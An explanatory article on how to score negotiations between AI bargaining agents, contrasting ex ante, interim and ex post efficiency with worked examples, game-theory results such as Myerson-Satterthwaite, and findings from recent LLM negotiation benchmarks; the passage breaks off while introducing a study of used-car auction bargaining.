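# Ex ante and ex post efficiency in scoring negotiation episodes

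## What is being scored: deals, lost surplus and the moment of judgement

Ex ante and ex post efficiency are two standards for judging how much of the possible gain from a deal negotiators obtained. An ex post judgement is made after the negotiation, with all private facts known, and counts a loss wherever a deal would have helped both sides but none was made. An ex ante judgement is made before either side has any private information, and averages over all the situations the parties might face. The two judgements can differ for the same conduct, because a way of bargaining can be sensible on average and still lose particular deals.

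Economists drew the distinction between ex ante and ex post efficiency with human traders in mind. It now matters to people who test AI agents, because firms have begun to let agents bargain for them. Walmart, for instance, uses agents built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots) to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026).

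### The terms, in one small sale

Suppose one agent is selling a second-hand camera for its owner and another wants to buy it for a client. The seller will not go below 40 dollars and the buyer will not go above 70. These limits are their **reservation values**, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. A sale at 50 dollars leaves the seller 10 dollars better off than no deal and the buyer 20 dollars better off. At 65, the gains are 25 and 5. Both sales produce a combined gain of 30 dollars over no deal, which is called the **surplus**. When price is the only issue, any deal acceptable to both sides obtains the whole surplus, and the price only determines how it is divided. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty between bargaining LLMs, makes this point when defining its measures.

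An **episode** is one complete negotiation, from the first offer to a deal or no deal. Its **scenario** consists of the camera, the rules about who may offer what and when, and what each side wants and knows. An agent's **policy** is the set of probabilities that it makes each possible move in each situation it may meet. "Open at 90, come down ten dollars a round, stop at 40" is a simple policy with no randomness. An LLM's policy is much more complicated, and nobody has written it down.

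The camera episode is **feasible**, because some deal would leave both parties better off than no deal. If it ends without a deal, which is called an **impasse**, the pair loses 30 dollars. Had the seller's limit been 80, no price would have suited both, and an impasse would have been the right result. Test sets often mix feasible and infeasible episodes. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) used 600 product listings, 400 with gains from trade and 200 without. Any deal on those 200 leaves at least one party with a loss, so an agent cannot do well by agreeing to everything.

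**Efficiency** is the share of the available surplus that the parties obtained. For one sale at one price, efficiency is all or nothing, but contracts with more terms allow results in between. In Liang and Xu's experiments, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity as well as a payment. The payment doesn't affect the total surplus, since one side pays what the other receives, but a badly chosen quantity reduces it. Their agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and obtained 95.4% of the surplus. Failed negotiations therefore explain only about one of the 4.6 percentage points lost, and most of the loss came from completed deals.

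The efficiency figure also depends on whether the score penalises delay. The same agents took nearly three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. When Liang and Xu reduced each party's gain by 10% to 60% for every extra round, depending on how impatient they had made that party, efficiency fell to 66.2%.

Total surplus does not show whether a deal leaves one party worse off. If the buyer's agent pays 80 dollars for a camera that its client values at 70, the seller gains 40, the buyer loses 10, and the surplus is still 30. Efficiency is 100%, yet the client would have been better off with no deal, so scorers have to count such deals separately. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest tier in none.

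### Why researchers count lost surplus

Lost surplus can be calculated, because the experimenter assigned the reservation values and can see whether a deal closed and on what terms. Judging tone, honesty, stubbornness or good faith from a transcript requires an opinion. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places negotiation between mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer, and open-ended writing, where a person or another model has to act as judge. A negotiation has an objective ending, but there is no objective check on the reasoning and language that lead to it.

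Recording how a negotiation ended takes some care, because in free conversation "these usually go for about 60" might be an offer, a guess or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by having their agents make and accept offers through formal commands, separate from the chat messages. A program could then score 15,000 negotiations among five models without a human annotator or a judge model.

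Those models closed between 86% and 98% of the feasible negotiations, depending on the model and its role. Deal rates are also easy to compute, but they give a missed gain of two dollars the same weight as a missed gain of two hundred. They also don't show how the two sides split the surplus. Among the agents that closed at least 97% of feasible episodes in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average share of the surplus that the agent won ranged from 52% to 69%. Zhang and colleagues call this share "surplus efficiency", which can confuse readers because it measures only one agent's gains. In a price negotiation, whatever that agent concedes in a closed deal goes to the other side, so a score for bargaining failure needs to use the pair's total surplus.

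Thirty dollars of lost surplus means that the parties missed a good deal, but the total doesn't show whether either of them bargained badly.

### One final demand

For example, suppose a seller has an item that costs it nothing, so its reservation value is zero. The item is worth between 0 and 100 dollars to the buyer, with every amount equally likely, and only the buyer knows the figure. The seller can make one final demand. The buyer accepts if the item is worth at least that much to it and otherwise walks away.

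Call the demand p. The buyer's value falls below p with probability p/100, so a sale happens with probability 1 − p/100, and the seller earns on average

p(1 − p/100).

Raising p brings in more per sale but produces fewer sales. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) describes this tension between the chance of a trade and its terms as fundamental to bargaining of this kind. The slope of the expression is 1 − p/50, which reaches zero at p = 50, where the seller makes a sale half the time and earns 25 dollars on average. The same problem appears in the lecture notes for *CS269I*, a course on incentives in computer science, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a price of 1/2 and average revenue of 1/4.

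Now take the pair together. A deal creates surplus equal to the buyer's value. If every episode ended in a deal, the average would be 50 dollars. With a demand of 50, only buyers with values from 50 to 100 accept. They make up half of all buyers and their values average 75, so the pair obtains 37.5 dollars per episode. The efficiency is 37.5/50, or 75%. The same calculation for other demands gives:

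| Demand | Episodes ending in impasse | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Pair's average gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9 | 40.5 | 49.5 | 99% |
| 30 | 30% | 21 | 24.5 | 45.5 | 91% |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 70 | 70% | 21 | 4.5 | 25.5 | 51% |
| 90 | 90% | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 19% |

Half the episodes fail at a demand of 50, but only a quarter of the value is lost, because the buyers who walk away are the ones with least to gain. Averaging efficiency across episodes (100% for a deal, 0% for an impasse) gives 50%. The measure of value is the total surplus obtained divided by the total available, which is 75%.

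Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, proved that a seller who can commit in advance to a way of selling does best to quote a single price and turn away any buyer who refuses it. Haggling lets the seller charge eager buyers more, but it also leads buyers to refuse a high price in the hope of a lower one, and the loss outweighs the gain. For the buyer in this example, with no others waiting, their formula again gives a price of 50.

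That result depends heavily on the seller's commitment to its first demand, which the rules of the example make final. Without that rule, a seller who had been refused would know that the item is worth less than 50 to the buyer, and would be tempted to make a second demand of 25, which would earn it another 12.5 dollars on average. A buyer who expected a second demand would refuse the first more often.

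### Before, during and after

Judged ex ante, before anyone has private information, this seller's policy of demanding 50 dollars is worth 25 dollars to the seller and 12.50 to the buyer, as the table shows.

An **interim** judgement is based on what each party knows once it has learned its own private information but not the other's. A buyer who expects a demand of 50 now expects to gain 30 if its value is 80 and nothing if its value is 30. The seller has no private information in this example, so its best demand is still 50.

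Ex post, everything is known, including the buyer's value. If that value was 80, the sale went through at 50 and the pair obtained the full 80 dollars. The seller may wish it had asked for more, but a higher price would only have moved money from the buyer to the seller. If the value was 30, the buyer walked away, the pair lost 30 dollars, and the episode's efficiency is zero, since any price between 0 and 30 would have left both better off.

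The seller made no mistake. A seller that always demands 30 dollars would make this sale, along with every other sale to a buyer with a value between 30 and 50. Those buyers are a fifth of the total and pay 30 dollars each, which adds 6 dollars to the average. But half of all buyers would have paid 50, and the seller now collects 20 dollars less from each of them, which subtracts 10. Its average falls from 25 dollars to 21. The seller could have made the lost sale without lowering its average only if it had known the buyer's value, which the scenario does not reveal.

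"No mistake" here means only that no other demand would have earned the seller more on average. A demand close to zero would have secured nearly all of the surplus for the pair but left the seller with almost none of it. Whether choosing a higher demand counts against the seller depends on whom the agent is supposed to serve.

When both sides hold private information, the interim moment matters more. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), gives an example in which an item is worth 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, with each value equally likely and private. Both parties report their values to a mediator, who applies a fixed rule for when they trade and at what price. Either party may misstate its value to get a better price, and a rule that removes this incentive must miss some beneficial trades. The rule that is best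 ex ante misses a beneficial trade in one case out of twelve and gives each party 16.67 dollars on average. But a seller who knows its value is 80 gets nothing from this rule. It would prefer another rule in the example, under which it expects 5 dollars and a seller with a value of 0 expects 25 instead of 33.33.

So the moment of judgement can change which rule looks best. Myerson applies the word "efficient" to the rule, not to its individual results. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) had earlier distinguished six concepts of efficiency by when efficiency is judged and whether the parties' incentives limit what is possible.

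Someone scoring the episode in which the buyer with a value of 30 walks away has to decide whether the score should describe the episode, the seller's policy or the two policies together. The episode has an efficiency of zero, the seller's policy is the best one available to it, and the two policies together obtain 75% of the surplus on average. All three statements are correct, but they would lead to very different reports on the seller.

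The seller above always demands 50, so the buyer's value alone determines how an episode ends. An LLM seller might demand 50 in one run of a scenario and 70 in the next, and this sampling noise can turn a deal into an impasse even if nothing else changes.

If a seller always demands 50 and meets ten new buyers, between two and eight of the negotiations will end in impasse about 98% of the time. A seller that always demands 30 would average three impasses, which is within that range, so ten episodes may not be enough to tell the two sellers apart.

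## Deciding what the score is about: an outcome, a policy or a pair of policies

In the one-demand example, the seller that always demands 50 dollars received three different marks because each was calculated differently. Let S be the surplus available in an episode, and let u_A and u_B be the gains of parties A and B compared with no deal.

The loss in a single episode is

S − (u_A + u_B),

and the episode's efficiency is (u_A + u_B)/S. Both figures describe one negotiation that has already happened.

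A score for A's policy is an average of A's own gain. Write π_A and π_B for the two policies and μ for the distribution of scenarios, including the private values. The score is

V(π_A) = E[u_A], with π_B and μ held fixed,

where E means the average over everything that can vary between episodes. B's gain does not enter, because A's agent works for A. A score for the pair counts both gains:

W(π_A, π_B) = E[u_A + u_B] / E[S].

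| Object scored | Formula | What the scorer must know or assume | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | S − (u_A + u_B) | Both reservation values and the terms of any deal | Recording the harm done |
| Policy | E[u_A] | A distribution of scenarios and a counterpart | Choosing or training a model to act for one party |
| Pair | E[u_A + u_B] / E[S] | A distribution of scenarios and both policies | Predicting how two models will fare together |

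Scoring a policy instead of a pair of policies can reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models against the same simulated counterpart. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of its feasible episodes and GLM-5.1 closed 95.1%. Since price was the only issue, Doubao and the counterpart were the more efficient pair. But GLM-5.1 won 72% of the surplus in the deals it closed, against Doubao's 52%. Its average share was also higher with impasses counted as zero, at 68.6% against 52.2%. A firm choosing an agent to bargain for it would therefore do better with GLM-5.1, setting aside that GLM-5.1 broke the rules of the exercise in 1.3% of episodes. Impasses are not in themselves a sign of skill, however. GPT-4o-mini closed only about half of its feasible episodes and won 36% of the surplus in the deals it closed.

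### A good demand for the seller, a poor arrangement for both

Although 50 dollars is the seller's best demand, the two parties could have arranged things better.

Suppose the seller and the buyer sign a contract before the buyer learns what the item is worth to it. The buyer pays a 30-dollar fee now and may take the item later at no further charge, which it will always do. The item's value to the buyer averages 50 dollars, so the buyer gains 20 on average, compared with 12.50 when the seller demands 50. The seller gets 30 dollars instead of an average of 25. Any fee between 25 and 37.50 would leave both better off on average than the demand of 50 does.

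The contract works only because they sign it before the buyer learns what the item is worth to it. A buyer who already knows that the item is worth 10 dollars to it will not pay a 30-dollar fee. If only buyers who value the item above 30 dollars sign, the fee has the same effect as a demand of 30, and the seller's average falls to 21. Some buyers who sign early will still regret it, because a buyer whose value turns out to be 10 loses 20 dollars.

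So the demand of 50 is sensible for the seller and still wasteful for the pair. In an episode that begins with an informed buyer, the seller's agent has no early contract to offer, and nothing it could have done would have produced the 30 and 20 dollars. The people who could have are those who decide when the agents meet and under what rules. A report on such a test needs both statements, because a developer would act on one and the designer of a marketplace on the other. (How much surplus the parties could still obtain after the buyer learns its value, the second-best, is a further calculation.)

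### Reasons to score outcomes

The best-known argument for distinguishing the two claims comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) objected to the way scholars had divided wars into unwanted and wanted ones. They held that leaders choose a wanted war because the gamble looks worthwhile, and inferred that no settlement existed that both sides would have preferred. Fearon replied that this inference confuses ex ante with ex post efficiency. As long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have been better off reaching the same final settlement without it, however attractive the gamble looked beforehand.

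In his illustration, two parties divide 100 dollars. Each can instead pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each on average, which is half of 100 less the 20. Every split from 31–69 to 69–31 is therefore better for both than fighting.

Fearon also showed that running a risk of war can be rational. Suppose A makes one demand, B either accepts it or fights, and A does not know what fighting would cost B. A's cost is still 20 dollars, and B's is either 10 or 45, with equal probability. Fighting is then worth either 40 or 5 dollars to B. If A demands 60 of the 100 dollars, B accepts in both cases (assuming it accepts when the two options are equal), and A gets 60. If A demands 95, B accepts only when its cost is 45, so A's average is half of 95 plus half of 30, or 62.50. The larger demand is better for A, even though it leads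 to war half the time. Each of those wars destroys 30 dollars, and a split of 45–55 would have given both parties more than they could expect from fighting.

Talking does not solve A's problem. B wants A to believe that B would lose little by fighting, whether or not that is true, so A learns nothing from an announcement that B loses nothing by making.

The 30 dollars are lost whatever A believed, so a scorer doesn't have to reconstruct A's beliefs or decide whether they were reasonable. The loss also raises a useful question, which Fearon treats as the central one about war, of why the parties didn't reach a settlement that both would have preferred. His main answers are that they had private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or that one of them couldn't be trusted to keep the agreement. An evaluator can look for either cause in a failed negotiation between AI agents without first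 deciding that one of them made a mistake.

Researchers who study **safe Pareto improvements** also treat losses as avoidable without asking who was unreasonable. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out plans for this work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. In one of its examples, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before verifying what the other has done, and the demands add up to 120%. Each AI might have a respectable argument that 60% is its fair share.

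A safe Pareto improvement is a change f in how the parties bargain that helps them whatever strategies they started with. If p stands for the original pair of strategies and f(p) for the changed pair, the condition is

u_i(f(p)) ≥ u_i(p) for every party i and every p in the class considered.

One candidate is a simulated war. The parties make the same demands as before, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting. In the case above, A demands 95 dollars and B, whose cost of fighting is 10, refuses. The simulation is an even lottery for the 100 dollars, so each gets 50 on average, whereas fighting would have given A 30 and B 40. Together they save the 30 dollars that fighting would have cost, and nobody has to judge whether 95 was too much.

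Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describe a dispute between two countries over a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, they get 5 and 0 respectively. If both send navies, each gets −10. The countries agree instead to write their choices on paper and carry out a prearranged plan for each combination. In the same order, the plans are worth 3.2 each, 5 and 2, and −5.5 each. If the countries choose on paper as they would have chosen at sea, neither is worse off in any case. Proving this does not require predicting which case will arise.

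The condition about choosing in the same way is important. In the 100-dollar example, a B whose cost of fighting is 45 dollars used to accept A's demand and keep 5 dollars. Once a free lottery worth 50 dollars replaces the war, that B would rather refuse, and A would get 50 dollars instead of 95. A would then have been better off never agreeing to the lottery. DiGiovanni treats it as an open problem that a change can be better for everyone ex post while each party, ex ante, has reason to fear that the other will bargain harder because of it. One proposed safeguard is that a party's demands should be the same as if its counterpart had not taken part in the scheme. Without a safeguard of this kind, the parties may be able to avoid losing surplus only by acting together.

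### Reasons to score policies

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) accepts much of Fearon's reasoning and argues that war between rational states generally requires uncertainty, because the parties would settle if they could foresee that a particular stand would lead to war. The same uncertainty must exist in disputes that end peacefully, since if it existed only before wars, the parties could use it to foresee them. Explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is therefore like explaining why a coin came up heads. Similarly, the score of the seller that demands 50 dollars depends in any one episode on which buyer it happens to meet.

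Luck of this kind averages out over many episodes, but a joint outcome score also rewards giving in, and more episodes do not correct that. In the one-demand example, a seller that demands 10 dollars obtains 99% of the surplus for the pair and 9 dollars for its owner. An agent that accepts any price within its limit never causes an impasse once it has an acceptable offer, and in a price negotiation it then gets the full score. Training a model on joint efficiency alone would therefore teach it to concede, which would hurt anyone who later relied on it to bargain.

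The agents that earn the most for themselves also lose some deals. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where LLM agents run simulated businesses and bargain with suppliers, the agents that captured the most surplus per deal were also the ones that occasionally held out until talks collapsed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, LLMs and statistical agents in a game of trading coloured chips. The statistical agents earned the highest surplus, with aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. A scorer who deducted marks for each failed proposal would have ranked some of the best earners lower, though neither result shows that every refusal was worthwhile.

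Joint scores can also hide who benefits. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games among more than 30 models and finds that greater capability raises joint efficiency but also increases what stronger agents take from weaker ones. The joint score reflects only the gain in efficiency. A simple remedy is to report each party's gain next to the total. The benchmark *GLEE* (2024) does this by measuring an agent's own gain separately from the efficiency and fairness of the result.

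A policy score has a weakness too, because an ex ante standard can excuse any demand if the scorer is free to choose the seller's beliefs. Demanding 90 dollars in the one-demand example earns the seller only 9 dollars on average. A defender could say that the seller believed half of all buyers valued the item at 90 dollars and the other half at 10. Under that belief, a demand of 90 dollars earns 45 on average, while a demand of 10 earns 10. Impasses in half the episodes would not count against this defense, since the seller would have expected them. Any demand is optimal if the seller believes that the buyer values the item at exactly that amount.

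The scorer must therefore fix the distribution of private values before running the episodes, and should preferably tell the agents what it is. Liang and Xu put the payoff formulas, the probabilities of high and low demand and the costs of delay in the prompt, and left the agents to work out what to offer. If the prompt omits the distribution, a bad offer may reflect a wrong guess about the market, and the score measures that guess along with the bargaining.

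The evaluator also has to specify beliefs about how the counterpart behaves. A demand of 50 is best against a buyer who accepts any price below its value, but perhaps not against one who refuses on principle to give up more than half. Zhang and colleagues programmed their counterpart's offers, acceptances and walk-aways and used the same program for every model. They argue that when the counterpart is another LLM, the result mixes the tested agent's competence with the counterpart's variability. However, a score obtained this way holds only for the programmed counterpart, and a model that does well against it may do worse against a commercial rival.

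### Scoring the pair

Liang and Xu found that a model's share of the surplus can depend heavily on its counterpart and its role. When the leading models of different companies bargained with each other, Google's Gemini won 67% of the surplus as buyer and 48% as seller, while Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% as seller. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two companies' models changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. Anyone reporting a score for "Qwen against Gemini" therefore needs to state which model is selling, and a full comparison of two models has four entries, one for each model selling to itself and one for each selling to the other.

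Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, extended this approach to nine LLM variants, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and some simple fixed strategies. The agents divided sets of items that each side valued differently. The researchers estimated the payoffs when these agents met and used them to define a **meta-game**, in which the only move is to choose which agent will negotiate for you. They then looked for equilibria, combinations of choices from which nobody would gain by switching alone.

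An invented example shows what this adds to a table of averages. Two clients each choose an agent, either firm or yielding, to divide a surplus of 100 dollars. Each entry gives the row client's average gain, then the column client's.

| | Yielding | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Firm | 70, 30 | 20, 20 |

Two firm agents often fail to agree, so together they obtain only 40 dollars. Two yielding agents obtain all 100 dollars, but either client could then gain 20 dollars by switching to a firm agent. That gain is the client's **regret**. If one client uses a firm agent and the other a yielding one, neither has a reason to switch. Clients who cannot coordinate on who yields may instead each pick the firm agent with probability 2/3, which is also an equilibrium. The pair then obtains 73 dollars on average, but someone who had tested the yielding agent only against copies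 of itself would have predicted 100.

Smithline and colleagues judged the equilibria by regret, total welfare and whether either party would have preferred the other's share. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, recalculating the results many times from random resamples of the data. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models of the time. Those models are now several generations old, so the method will stay useful longer than the ranking.

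The Tough result also shows a limit of pair scores. "Hardest to exploit" means hardest for the opponents in the test, and a crude strategy left out of the test might exploit the agent more than any of them do. The equilibrium also depends on which agents are available. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) builds a similar meta-game from GLEE's data on 13 models and recalculates the equilibria for different sets of available models. In the invented table, removing the firm agent raises the predicted efficiency to 100%, even though the yielding agent bargains as before.

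### Combining episodes into one number

Scores for policies and pairs are averages, and there are two common ways to take them. For n feasible episodes, with G_i the joint gain and S_i the available surplus in episode i, the mean of the ratios is

(1/n) × Σ (G_i / S_i),

and the ratio of the totals is

Σ G_i / Σ S_i.

Suppose a pair loses a surplus of 1 dollar in one episode and obtains a surplus of 100 dollars in another. The mean of the ratios is 50%, but the ratio of the totals is 100/101, or 99%. If the pair instead obtains the 1 dollar and loses the 100, the mean is still 50%, but the ratio of the totals falls to 1%.

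The ratio of the totals is the right figure for harm because it counts every lost dollar equally. It is also a sample estimate of W, using the formula given earlier. The mean of the ratios counts every episode equally, which suits a test set that mixes cheap and expensive goods, where a few expensive items would otherwise decide the result. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of average for the share that one agent wins. Reporting both figures takes little extra work and helps show where the failures occurred. If the mean is well below the ratio of the totals, the failures were mostly in episodes with little to gain, as in the one-demand example. The scorer should choose the headline figure before seeing the results.

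Infeasible episodes have no surplus to divide by, so they cannot enter the mean of the ratios. Including them in a deal rate is misleading. A third of the listings that Bergemann and colleagues used had no gains from trade, so a perfect pair would close 67% of negotiations, and a pair that closed more would be making mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report a separate rate of agreement in infeasible episodes, which was zero for 12 of their 13 models and 0.17% for the other. In a calculation of total value, a deal in an infeasible episode can count as a loss. If a seller with a limit of 80 dollars sells to a buyer with a limit of 70, the pair has destroyed 10 dollars of value, whatever the price.

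Scoring delay requires deciding whose time to value. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the strongest tier of models obtained 98.9% of the surplus before any discount for delay and took 3.25 rounds on average, while the weakest tier obtained 91.0% in 2.75 rounds. If we roughly assume that every negotiation lasts the average number of rounds for its tier, the weaker models score higher once each extra round reduces the parties' gains by more than about 15%, so the ranking depends on the discount the scorer chooses.

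Liang and Xu distinguish between how much the client actually loses from delay and the level of patience the client writes into the agent's prompt. The score should use the actual loss, because the level in the prompt is part of the agent's policy, and a client may set it high or low to get better terms. Where delay causes no actual loss, as in most laboratory tests, it makes sense to report efficiency without a deduction for delay and give the number of rounds beside it.

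Outcomes worse than no deal should keep their negative values. *E-Commerce Bench* and Zhang and colleagues both do this for an agent's own gain, so paying above the limit lowers the average. If the scorer raised such losses to zero, an agent that overpaid would score the same as one that walked away. However, negative values can distort a mean of ratios when the surplus is tiny. An agent that pays 10 dollars over its limit in an episode with a surplus of 2 dollars scores −500%, which cancels five perfect episodes. Zhang and colleagues set a minimum surplus for their feasible scenarios, which limits this effect.

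A failed negotiation can also end in something worse than both sides walking away. Suppose the camera buyer of the first example, with a surplus of 30 dollars at stake, answers a refusal by carrying out a threat that costs each side 20 dollars. The joint gain is −40 dollars, the loss is 70 dollars and the efficiency is −133%. If the score cannot go below zero, the recorded loss is only 30 dollars, the same as for an ordinary impasse. A count of impasses doesn't measure the size of the loss at all. If two agents learned to settle their failures by simulated war instead of real war, each failure would do less harm, but the count would stay the same.

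## Choosing the yardstick: how much surplus could have been obtained

Every efficiency figure so far has compared what the parties obtained with the total available surplus, which economists call the **first-best**. Two agents with private information may be unable to reach the first-best under any rules, because each can gain by hiding what it knows. The **second-best** is the most they can obtain when either can withhold or misstate its information. A pair that obtains 84% of the available surplus falls 16% short of the first-best but may have reached the second-best.

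### Six meanings of "efficient"

Holmstrom and Myerson treated efficiency as a property of a rule, which specifies what happens for every combination of private values. A rule is efficient if no alternative would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Whether a rule meets this test depends on at which of three moments people compare the rules, and on whether the alternatives include every conceivable rule or only those under which the parties have reason to reveal what they know. This gives six concepts of efficiency.

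| Moment | A better rival must harm neither party, judged by | Name if every rule counts as a rival | Name if only rules that give no reason to lie count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | its average over all cases | Ex ante efficient | Ex ante incentive efficient |
| Interim | its expected gain at each private value it might have | Interim efficient | Interim incentive efficient |
| Ex post | its gain in each combination of values | Ex post efficient | Ex post incentive efficient |

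When a rule is compared with every other rule, ex ante efficiency is a stricter test than ex post efficiency, even though it averages over good and bad luck. Suppose a rule produces no deal between a seller who will accept no less than 40 dollars and a buyer who will pay no more than 70. Another rule could have them trade at 55 and leave every other case unchanged. Each party would gain 15 dollars whenever this case arises and lose nothing in the others, so both averages would rise. The original rule is therefore not ex ante efficient, and neither is any other rule that leaves the parties without a deal when both could gain from one.

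Some rules pass the ex post test but fail the ex ante one. Suppose Ann and Bob share a boat and no money changes hands. On sunny days the boat is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and on cloudy days the values are reversed. A rule that gives it to Bob on sunny days and to Ann on cloudy days is ex post efficient, because switching on any one day would hurt whoever has the boat. But if half the days are sunny, switching every day would raise each person's average from 0.5 to 5. In price bargaining between parties who care only about their average gain in money, the two tests agree, because any ex post efficient rule gives the pair the largest possible total gain.

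Defending an impasse as "inefficient ex post but efficient ex ante" is therefore a mistake unless the comparison is restricted to workable alternatives. The change to "trade at 55" may not be workable, because a buyer with a limit of 90 who used to pay 65 might now claim a limit of 70. The example from Myerson's lecture, with an item worth 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, illustrates this incentive to misreport. If a mediator always set the price halfway between the reported values, a seller with a value of 0 would expect 30 dollars from reporting honestly and 45 from claiming 80.

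The mediator can remove the temptation to lie by cancelling one in six of the trades in which exactly one party reports the less eager value, and pricing the rest of those trades at that party's limit. The seller then earns 33.33 dollars whether he lies or tells the truth. The cancelled trades cost the pair 1.67 dollars out of an average surplus of 35 dollars.

The need for honesty makes this waste unavoidable when each party can also refuse to take part after learning its own value. An agent that reads its limit in the prompt before the talks begin can normally refuse in this way. Parties who sign a contract before learning their values, as with the 30-dollar fee described earlier, can meet the need for honesty and still make every worthwhile trade.

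### The limit on voluntary trade

In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can produce every worthwhile trade if both parties take part voluntarily, act in their own interest and receive no money from outside. The proof assumes that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are private and independent of each other, and that their ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure a deal is worthwhile.

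The theorem covers free conversation as well as formal bidding because of the revelation principle, which Myerson explains with a mediator. If two parties use strategies that neither would gain by changing, bluffs included, a mediator could ask both for their true values and then carry out those strategies for them. Neither would gain by lying to the mediator, since the same gain would have been available by bluffing differently in the original procedure. Every such outcome can therefore also be reached by a rule under which both parties report their values truthfully, so a limit on what those rules can achieve applies to all procedures.

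In the standard case, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Half of all episodes are then feasible, and the first-best surplus averages 1/6 per episode, counting infeasible episodes as zero.

Suppose some procedure achieved this. A buyer with a value of 0.61 could behave exactly like one with a value of 0.60, pay the same, and receive an item worth 0.01 more to it. It would trade with probability 0.60, the chance that the seller's cost is below 0.60. So the buyer at 0.61 must expect to gain at least 0.01 × 0.60 more than the buyer at 0.60, or it would imitate that buyer. Adding up these steps from a value of zero shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives sellers an average of at least 1/6. The two sides together would therefore need an average gain of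 at least 1/3, but trade creates an average of only 1/6.

Giving up the least valuable trades closes the gap. If the parties trade only when v exceeds c by at least t, they need a total of (1 − t)³/3, and trade creates a surplus of 1/6 − t²/2 + t³/3.

| Smallest gain that leads to a trade (t) | Gains the parties need | Surplus created | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 100% |
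| 0.10 | 0.243 | 0.162 | 97.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.171 | 0.149 | 89.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 84.4% |
| 0.30 | 0.114 | 0.131 | 78.4% |

The two amounts first match at t = 1/4, where the surplus is 9/64, or 84.4% of the first-best. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can obtain more.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. In a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed, also in 1983, the buyer writes down a bid and the seller writes down an asking price, without seeing each other's figure. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

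These asks are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. A buyer who raises a bid b slightly trades with a few more sellers, gaining v − b from each, but pays half the increase more to every seller who asks between 1/4 and b. The two effects balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, so the buyer has no better bid than b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The bid reaches the ask only when the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.70 bids 0.55 and a seller with a cost of 0.50 asks 0.583, so they don't trade and forgo a gain of 0.20. If the buyer's value were 0.90, it would bid 0.683 and they would trade at 0.633.

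About 44% (7/16) of feasible episodes end in impasse. As in the one-demand example, these are the episodes with the least at stake. The average missed gain is 0.119, compared with 0.333 for all feasible episodes and 0.5 for completed trades, so impasses lose only 15.6% of the available surplus. No voluntary procedure could have given these traders more in total, so someone who looked only at the impasse rate might wrongly conclude that they bargain badly.

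The same game has worse equilibria. If the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The second-best is only one of the ex ante incentive efficient rules, the one with the largest total surplus. If the seller instead makes a single final demand, its best demand is (1 + c)/2. The pair then obtains 75% of the first-best, but the seller's average gain rises from 0.070 to 0.083. No rule could give the buyer more without giving the seller less, so this rule is also incentive efficient. In the earlier one-demand example, where only the buyer had private information, the second-best is the full surplus, since a demand of zero would always produce a sale. A quarter of the surplus was lost there because the seller could choose the price.

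### Used-car dealers fall short of both standards

At American wholesale auctions, used-car dealers buy cars from other dealers, banks, manufacturers and rental companies. The seller sets a secret minimum price. If the bidding stops below it, the highest bidder may bargain with the seller, usually through phone calls from the auction house. The auction price becomes the first offer. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, analysed about 265,000 such sequences from 2007 to 2010, including those that ended without a sale.

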